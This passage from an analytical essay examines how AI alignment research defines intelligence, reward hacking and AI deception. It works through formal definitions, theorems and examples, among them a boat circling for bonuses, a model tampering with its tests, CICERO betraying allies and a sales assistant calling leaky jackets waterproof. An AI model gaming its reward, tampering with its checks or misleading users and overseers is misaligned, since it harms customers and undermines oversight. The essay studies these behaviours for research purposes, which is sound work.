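| Adapting to environments | Too broad | Potentially high | Nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor | "Learning" differs for humans and AI | Satisfactory | Worse than adaptation |
| Predicting | Leaves out action | "Prediction" differs for humans and AI | High | Excellent |

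Chen considers prediction the most promising approach and extends it. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. The requirement to benefit excludes weather-forecasting systems, which make predictions but don't use them. He concludes that this is the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI.

The criteria exclude some proposals, such as Chen's example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to the explicandum. The criteria alone do not produce the rest of his ranking. Carnap measured fruitfulness by laws and theorems, whereas Chen asks whether researchers can test the definition with reasonable resources and whether the results match performance outside the test. Both of Chen's tests favour prediction and count against Legg and Hutter's measure,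 which would rank well ahead if fruitfulness were judged by the number of theorems. Chen also requires that no definition be seriously deficient on any criterion, including simplicity, which Carnap ranked last.

Some verdicts also depend on how Chen interprets the candidate definitions. He discusses Legg and Hutter's definition as one based on adaptation, and objects that bacteria adapt too and that adaptation ignores planning for the future. The first objection is weaker against Legg and Hutter's formula, which measures degrees of intelligence and could give bacteria a very low score. The second does not apply to the formula, because planning ahead can raise an agent's score. In one of their environments, for example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb it for no reward and then get a larger one by sliding down.

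Chen's reading of Chollet is more doubtful. He takes the definition to assume unlimited data, and objects that it would count AI systems as far more intelligent than people because they can quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of examples. But Chollet wants to control for experience because unlimited experience can produce skill without intelligence. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three is inefficient by his standard.

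Wang and Chen therefore start from the same four criteria and arrive at different definitions, partly because they weight the criteria differently. Each also has to decide what the definition is for, what counts as a sign of fruitfulness, and which version of a rival definition to assess, and these decisions contribute to the difference. Because Chen sets out his reasons under four headings, readers can at least see where someone who prefers another definition would disagree.

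### Hackable reward functions

The rival definitions of reward hacking are easier to compare because they share a mathematical framework. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. The designers supply a reward function as a proxy for what they want. In one case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game circled, collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

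Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the total reward that policy *π* can expect according to the true reward function, which expresses what the designers want, and *J*₂(*π*) the total according to the proxy. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* such that

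*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π′*) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π′*).

The true reward and the proxy are *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

Suppose a household robot makes a single choice among three routines, and its designers reward it only for cleaning the whole house.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
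|---|---|---|
| A: clean the whole house | 2 | 1 |
| B: clean one room | 1 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the two reward functions are unhackable, because the proxy gives B and C the same reward but never reverses the order of any two policies. Suppose the robot may also choose at random, and let M be the policy of doing A with probability 1/4 and C otherwise. M has a lower expected true reward than B (0.5 against 1) but a higher expected proxy reward (0.25 against 0), so the two functions are now hackable.

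This argument works in general if a system can choose at random between whole policies. Two unhackable functions must share a best policy and a worst policy (here A and C), unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Some mixture of A and C matches B's true reward (here half of each), and some mixture matches B's proxy reward (here C alone). Any mixture between these two, such as M, is worse than B by one function and better by the other. There is no such reversal only if the two mixtures are the same whichever policy takes B's place, and then the functions rank all policies in the same order.

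Skalse and colleagues proved by other means that the same holds for all stationary policies, which choose action probabilities from the current state alone. If two reward functions are unhackable over all such policies, then they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also applies to smaller sets of policies that include at least one policy together with all its slight variations.

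Considering only policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy therefore does not prevent such reversals. In the example, doing A 90 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a true reward of 1.8 and a proxy reward of 0.9. Doing A 88 per cent of the time and B otherwise has a true reward of 1.88 and a proxy reward of 0.88. The order is again reversed, although the differences are small. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, such as the three routines without random choices, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

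### Whether a definition can be too strict

The definition of hackability is fruitful by Carnap's standard because it led to a theorem about all reward functions in a large class of environments. From the theorem, Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will be hackable if treated as a proxy for human values in general. They conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimization, or else give up optimizing reward functions.

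But a concept that applies to almost every proxy gives little help in choosing between them. The robot's proxy is hackable, even though a robot that maximizes it will do exactly what its owner wants. A proxy that rewards the robot for smashing the furniture is also hackable.

The definition is also quite unlike the informal concept. People use "reward hacking" for something a system does, whereas hackability is a relation between two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it includes in the comparison policies that would do a lot of good but score badly on the proxy, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to produce them. For example, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

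Skalse and colleagues were strict because training moves through many policies on the way to the best one and may stop at any of them. A robot that started with B could move to M, because the proxy is higher there, and leave the house dirtier on average than before. They wanted to know which conditions rule this out.

The definition covers far too much to be similar enough to "reward hacking". However, "unhackable" is a good explicatum of "safe to optimize, whatever course the training takes", and it is fruitful because the theorem shows that almost no proxy is safe in this sense. This is close to what Wentworth wanted from a True Name. Skalse and colleagues also suggest a weaker version, which would ignore reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some fixed amount. With a limit of 0.1, the reversal among the robot's nearly best policies would no longer count, since it reduces the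 true reward by only 0.08, but the one between B and M still would.

### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, began by stating two adequacy conditions, neither of which Skalse and colleagues' definition meets. The first is that a definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the designers' aims. A system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will produce terrible results, but it has not hacked a proxy, because there was no proxy. The second is that a definition should specify how low the true reward has to fall, since a mediocre result is not yet reward hacking.

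Laidlaw and colleagues meet both conditions by defining proxies and reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

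The first example is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. This correlation breaks down when the cars are trained to maximize average speed. They block the slip roads onto the motorway, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

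On this definition, the cleaning robot's proxy is not hackable, which agrees with what the owner would say. Suppose the base policy chooses each routine one third of the time. The correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.87, and the policy that maximizes the proxy has a true reward of 2, compared with 1 for the base policy.

The definition also led to a theorem. Let *r* be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

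gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)].

Here *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, one divides how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy, averages this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracts 1. The theorem holds for any policy that produces only combinations the base policy sometimes produces.

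For the robot that always cleans the whole house, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3, so *χ*² is 3 − 1 = 2. The gain in proxy reward is about 1.41 standard deviations, and the square-root term is about 0.71. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.82 standard deviations, or 0.67 units, and the actual gain is 1 unit.

The theorem suggests rewarding the system for a high proxy score and penalizing it for departing from the base policy. Developers of language models already use such a penalty, but it compares only the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes in these probabilities can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalize differences in how often the system reaches each situation.

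They tested this in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
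| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five cases, so all five count as reward hacking. With the new penalty, it stayed above the base policy's in every case. However, these figures use whichever penalty strength worked best, presumably as judged by the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength this way.

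Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition only in environments that people already regarded as examples of reward hacking. The experiments showed that the definition covers some clear cases, but the researchers did not look for cases that it wrongly includes or leaves out. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 programming problems before training, and its developers then reward it for passing automatic tests. After training, it solves 30 problems and tampers with the tests for the other 70. Most programmers would call this a clear case of reward hacking, but if the true reward is the number of problems solved, the definition leaves it out because that reward has risen from 20 to 30. Skalse and colleagues' definition counts the proxy as hackable, because a policy that honestly solved 40 problems would have a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward than the one that cheats.

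Laidlaw and colleagues could reply that the true reward should include a penalty for tampering. Whether tampering counts as reward hacking would then depend on the size of the penalty. It would also depend on the base policy, since a system can cheat more without scoring below a weaker one. Choosing a base policy resembles choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence, but it is less arbitrary because the model developers started from is usually an obvious candidate.

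Other researchers have begun to use the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it, describing it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version, and proves that one way of correcting a proxy yields reward functions that are not hackable. This is some evidence of fruitfulness, but not much, because the definition only gives a name to what follows immediately from an earlier theorem, that the best policy for the corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy.

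Both definitions are only as exact as the true reward function, which they take as given. Researchers can write this function down for a simulation, but nobody has a formula for what people want from a language model's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a system directly on the large model, because they had found that a system could hack it too with enough optimization.

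## Two definitions of AI deception, and what keeping or replacing a concept implies

People usually explain deception in terms of beliefs and intentions. A person deceives a listener by getting him to believe something she knows is false. Whether an AI system has either is controversial, so anyone who defines AI deception has to explain what beliefs and intentions are in a machine or define deception without them.

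### Deception with belief and intention

Francis Ward and colleagues chose to explain them in 2023, starting from philosophers' accounts of lying and deception. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition *φ* on this definition if:

1. S intentionally causes a decision or action of T's;
2. T believes *φ*, and *φ* is false; and
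3. S does not believe that *φ* is true.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention within causal games, which model how agents' decisions affect one another and the outcomes they care about. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether another policy would be just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed to happen anyway. For example, driving to work gets a commuter to her office and also warms her engine. She intends to get to the office, because if she were certain to end up there whatever she did, she could just as well stay in bed. She does not intend to warm the engine, because even if it were certain to warm up anyway, she would still have to drive to get to work.

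An agent believes *φ* if it acts as though it had observed that *φ* is true and would act differently if it observed that *φ* is false. By this definition, a walker who takes an umbrella believes that it will rain if she would leave the umbrella at home after learning that it will stay dry. If an agent's behaviour does not depend on *φ*, nobody can identify a belief about *φ* from its behaviour.

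The definition covers people and machines that mislead without lying, for example by telling a selective truth. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment in which game characters were built to deceive simulated players. The characters used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8 per cent of their successful deceptions. A definition limited to false statements would exclude nearly all of these.

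### Deception as a pattern of false beliefs

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception without requiring the system to have beliefs or intentions. On their definition, an AI system deceives if it systematically induces false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This means that its behaviour regularly tends to produce false beliefs because it is optimizing for something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. Because they want to reduce risk, they think it is enough to ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

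One of Park and colleagues' examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to defend it there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. This is deception under Park and colleagues' definition whether or not CICERO intended anything.

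Elsewhere, Park and colleagues describe the false beliefs as "a means to" some other outcome, which is a stricter requirement. A language model trained on human writing may repeat the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. It would imitate human writing just as well if no reader believed the myth, so the false belief is not a means to anything. Park and colleagues still count such imitation as deception, so the looser wording fits their examples better.

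### A sales assistant under both definitions

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and its developers reward the model only for purchases. Some of the shop's jackets are waterproof and others leak. The model learns to tell everyone who asks that a jacket will keep them dry in heavy rain. Nobody told it to say this about the leaky jackets, and engineers who examine the model find no plan to mislead anyone. Of 1,000 customers who ask about a leaky jacket, 300 buy it, but only 100 of those 300 would have bought it after an honest answer.

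In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models for sales in a simulation. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent, and such behaviour appeared even in models explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

The shop's assistant clearly deceives customers in Park and colleagues' sense. It regularly gives them a false belief, and does so because its developers optimized it for purchases. It also deceives any customer who believed the claim but decided against the jacket for some other reason.

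Ward and colleagues' definition takes longer to apply. The 200 customers who bought the jacket only because of the claim meet condition 2, because they acted as though the jacket were waterproof and would have acted differently if they had known it leaks. The other 100 buyers would have bought it anyway, so their purchases do not show whether they believed the claim.

The assistant says the same thing about every jacket, so nobody can tell from this behaviour what it believes about any of them. But condition 3 requires only that it not believe the claim. On Ward and colleagues' account, an agent believes a claim only if it would act differently on learning that the claim is false. The assistant would not act differently, so it meets the condition.

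Condition 1 is the difficult one to apply, because it depends on what the assistant prefers, which we don't know. If the assistant pursues purchases, it causes them intentionally, because an honest answer would serve it equally well if the customer were certain to buy. But the developers' decision to reward purchases does not show that the trained assistant pursues them. It may only have acquired a habit of saying "This will keep you dry", and might say it even to a customer who has already paid.

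Starace and colleagues instead judge intention by a system's design. They count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason the system is structured as it is. By this definition the assistant is probably deceptive, since training gave it the habit because the habit led to purchases. But the intention then seems to belong to the developers or their training method, while someone who asks whether the assistant is deceptive may be asking about the assistant itself.

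The two definitions are closer than they first appear. Starace and colleagues call Ward's definition behavioural because it replaces mental states with facts about how an agent acts and would act. Ward's definition also departs from the usual philosophical account, in which a deceiver intends to cause the false belief itself, because condition 1 mentions only the decision. Ward and colleagues thus explicate belief and intention and keep both in their definition of deception, whereas Park and colleagues require neither of the deceiver.

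### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Later authors have continued both approaches. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) borrows from research on deception among animals. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's resulting action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own.

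They want to avoid attributing intentions to AI systems, but their last condition still attributes beliefs to those systems. To classify the sales assistant, someone would have to find out what it believes about the jacket. The condition also allows the receiver's belief to be true. A shop's records might wrongly list a waterproof jacket as leaky, and an assistant relying on them might call the jacket waterproof to make a sale. The customer would then count as deceived despite having learned the truth. Neither Ward's definition nor Park's has this result.

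Chen, Fang and colleagues also offer three observable signs that distinguish deception from a model's ordinary errors. In deception, the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it causes the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender. Researchers could look for these signs without first deciding what the model believes, so the signs seem more useful than the definition.

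In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) restores the requirement of intention, defining deceit as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The objective may come from outside the system, for example from a prompt.

Shkolnikov argues for this with the example of a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. Someone who looks only at the result would call this deceitful, although nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on the user. The example is a good objection to judging deception by single outcomes, but it does not refute Park and colleagues, who require a systematic pattern that results from optimization.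 Shkolnikov accepts that their definition is useful for classifying risks, but considers it too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

To find out, he compares false answers that bring an advantage with false answers that do not. A trading system that denies a trade it made can keep its profit, while one that admits to a trade it never made gains nothing. If a model tends to give only the profitable false answer, that is some evidence that the profit contributes to its answer. The evidence is limited because the sales assistant would also make only profitable errors if it habitually called every jacket waterproof. Varying what customers know would be more informative. If the assistant stopped making the claim to customers who had seen a laboratory report, its answers would depend on its chances of misleading them. Shkolnikov adds that even this would not show that the strategy originated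 in the model, which may have learned it from its training text or instructions.

### What follows from keeping the concept

A definition that retains belief and intention still addresses what people wanted assurance about. Someone who fears that an AI system will deceive its overseers usually imagines that it knows the truth and hides it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise treats the risk of scheming as inherently a matter of what a system believes and wants. The remedy also depends on whether the system knows the truth. If a control system reports that an open valve is closed because its sensor is broken, engineers should replace the sensor, but a better sensor will not help if the system already knows that the valve is open.

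The main objection is that AI systems may not have the kind of beliefs that the concept presupposes. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a model's beliefs are less stable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. A model might treat a claim as true in one conversation and as false in another where it is playing a character.

One reply is to ask what the model believes in a particular situation, as Ward's test does. This often gives an answer, but we then learn little about whether a model will deceive people in the next situation from finding that it does not in this one. Park and colleagues offer another reply, although their own definition does not depend on it. Many philosophers hold that a state is a belief if it plays a certain role in producing behaviour, whatever the system is made of. On this view, if we need beliefs and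 goals to explain what CICERO does, that is a reason to think it has them. Other philosophers also require suitable internal representations, so the question remains open for many systems.

Keeping the concept also means keeping its vagueness. For example, people disagree about whether a harmful side effect is intentional, so any formal test of intention will contradict some of their judgments.

One proposal in alignment is therefore to analyse the relevant informal concepts before formalizing them. Formalizing every morally significant concept looks hopeless, but formalizing a few might be enough, such as those needed for corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it). Researchers would list the concepts that matter for safety, review what philosophers have written about each, and try to apply the results in technical work. They might find that a concept has a simple core,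 that it needs dividing into several, or that it has no core simple enough to write down, in which case a system would have to learn it from examples.

The proposal does not require philosophers to agree on definitions, though sceptics say conceptual analysis has failed because philosophers have rarely agreed on how to define anything important. Carnap's distinction between two concepts of probability was useful even to people who rejected his definitions of both, and Ward and colleagues took most of the structure of their definition from philosophers. The proposal is best understood as a call for more work on Carnap's first step, clarifying the explicandum (the informal concept to be made precise).

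### What follows from replacing it

Researchers who adopt Park and colleagues' definition can test a system by measuring what people believe after using it, without settling whether the system has a mind. Exact replacements for "intention" can also support theorems. For example, Ward and colleagues proved that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it cannot influence.

A result about the replacement concept does not automatically provide the assurance people wanted from the original, which is Strawson's objection applied to AI deception. Suppose the shop gives its assistant accurate product data, retrains it, and finds that customers no longer form false beliefs about jackets. This is good evidence that customers can rely on what the assistant tells them about jackets, but weak evidence that it would report its own mistakes to the shop, which is a different task with different incentives.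 That conclusion needs a separate argument, which is easy to forget when people summarize the result as "the assistant does not deceive."

Keeping the word "deception" can also cause needless alarm. A reader who hears that a language model "deceives" people about arthritis will probably imagine a motive, although the model may only be repeating claims from its training data.

Some critics say that a language model merely plays roles, or merely predicts the next word without understanding it. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt deceptive roles, and that some of its predictions induce true beliefs in people while others induce false ones. Researchers can observe this difference and should not wait for philosophers to agree about minds. The observable difference is a good reason to study the behaviour, but not to call it deception. "Systematically misleading" would describe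 it equally well and suggest less about motives. But laws already use the word "deceptive". Starace and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain systems that use deceptive techniques, so researchers who want to inform its enforcement have a reason to connect their results with that word.

A compromise is to keep the word and record which definition each author uses. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* summarizes a talk in which Javier Gomez-Lavin proposed this for "working memory". He argued that cognitive scientists often discuss a broad, philosophically loaded concept in a paper's introduction and then measure something much narrower. He proposed cataloguing the definitions they actually use, instead of imposing one or giving up the word. The post suggests doing the same in alignment research and lists deception as a candidate.

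The field needs a catalogue of definitions. Starace and colleagues report that in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent gave no formal definition of deception. A catalogue would help readers notice when two papers measure different things, though they would still have to decide which definition suits the assurance they want.

### Naming the harm

Park and colleagues still require that the system be optimizing for something other than the truth. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) drops this requirement too. It classifies an AI system's behaviour as deceptive if that behaviour reliably misleads others, who may then accept false information and act on it. It lists the system's inaccurate picture of the world as one possible cause. On this definition, a navigation system deceives drivers if an old map makes it send them towards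 a bridge that no longer exists.

That may be the right result for a safety standard, because the drivers are in the same danger whatever the cause. But once the definition covers honest mistakes, the reason for preventing "deception" has to be that misleading people causes harm, rather than that deceivers are untrustworthy. Misleading people is not always harmful. The poker program Pluribus bluffs its opponents, for example, but they agreed to a game in which players bluff. The AI Act's prohibition, as Starace and colleagues describe it, applies to deceptive techniques only when they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm.

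Naming the harm can bring moral and political disputes into a technical definition. A shop might count only the money that customers lose, while a customer who got soaked on a mountain would want the danger counted too. If the definition names no harm, whoever decides which false beliefs to measure still makes this choice, and other people have less chance to object.

### What "AI safety" should mean

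Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, apply conceptual engineering to the name of the field. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. Many researchers would say they already accept this definition, but in practice they often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering, and treat research on bias or privacy as marginal.

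Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with two purposes for the concept: to explain what unites the field's typical research and to help reduce harm from AI. They expect some surprising classifications, but warn that a concept too far from the usual understanding of the field risks changing the subject.

On the first purpose, they argue that a restriction to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much ordinary safety research, which studies existing systems. It would also hide connections between problems. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. A restriction to engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people.

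On the second purpose, they compare a research community that funds projects solely by how much it expects them to reduce harm with communities that first exclude some projects because of their subject or method. They expect the first to reduce harm more effectively. They say it would not neglect catastrophic risks, because work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to.

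This answer assumes that the community can judge which projects deserve priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. Funders might therefore favour it even where work on future systems would prevent more harm. In that case, reserving a budget for catastrophic risks could work better than open competition. But funders could reserve such a budget without limiting the term "AI safety" to catastrophes.

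### A checklist for a proposed definition

Anyone who proposes a formal definition can write down six things before using it. For example, suppose the shop defines its assistant's *misleading rate* as the percentage of customers who hold a false belief about a product after talking to the assistant, minus the percentage who hold one after reading a plain fact sheet instead. A false belief counts only if correcting it would change the customer's decision. The shop randomly assigns 500 customers to the assistant and 500 to the fact sheet. It finds such beliefs in 150 customers who talked to the assistant and 60 who read the sheet, so the rate is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points.

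1. *Purpose.* The shop wants to limit how many customers make a bad decision because of a false belief that the assistant gave them. It is not investigating whether the assistant has hidden aims, so it can leave out belief and intention on the assistant's side. It also cannot cite a low rate as proof that there are no such aims.

2. *Explicandum.* The informal concept is "misleading", as customers use the word when they complain about a sales pitch. It is not "lying", and it does not include bluffing in a game.

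3. *Adequacy conditions.* The definition must count true statements that leave a false impression, leave out false beliefs that customers would have had anyway, and treat a habitual false claim like a calculated one. The misleading rate meets the first condition because it depends on what customers believe, not on whether the assistant's sentences are true. The comparison with the fact sheet is meant to meet the second, and the third holds because the definition does not mention intention.

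4. *Known departures.* An assistant with outdated product data could have a high rate, although people would call it mistaken rather than misleading. The shop can accept this, since its customers get wet either way. An assistant whose lies nobody believes would have a low rate. This departure is more serious, because later customers might be more trusting.

5. *Surplus properties.* The rate depends on how good the fact sheet is, which has nothing to do with whether the assistant misleads people. If a badly written sheet left 100 of its 500 readers with a false belief, the rate would fall from 18 points to 10 without any change in the assistant. The shop should therefore settle on the sheet before it tests anything.

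6. *Expected optimization pressure.* If the shop measures the rate once, for a finished assistant, small faults in the definition may do little damage. If developers train the assistant to lower the rate, it may learn to be accurate about whatever the questionnaire covers, such as rain, and to win sales by misleading customers about refunds. The developers can keep some questions out of training and check whether customers do worse on those, but this will reveal the problem only on topics that somebody thought to ask about.
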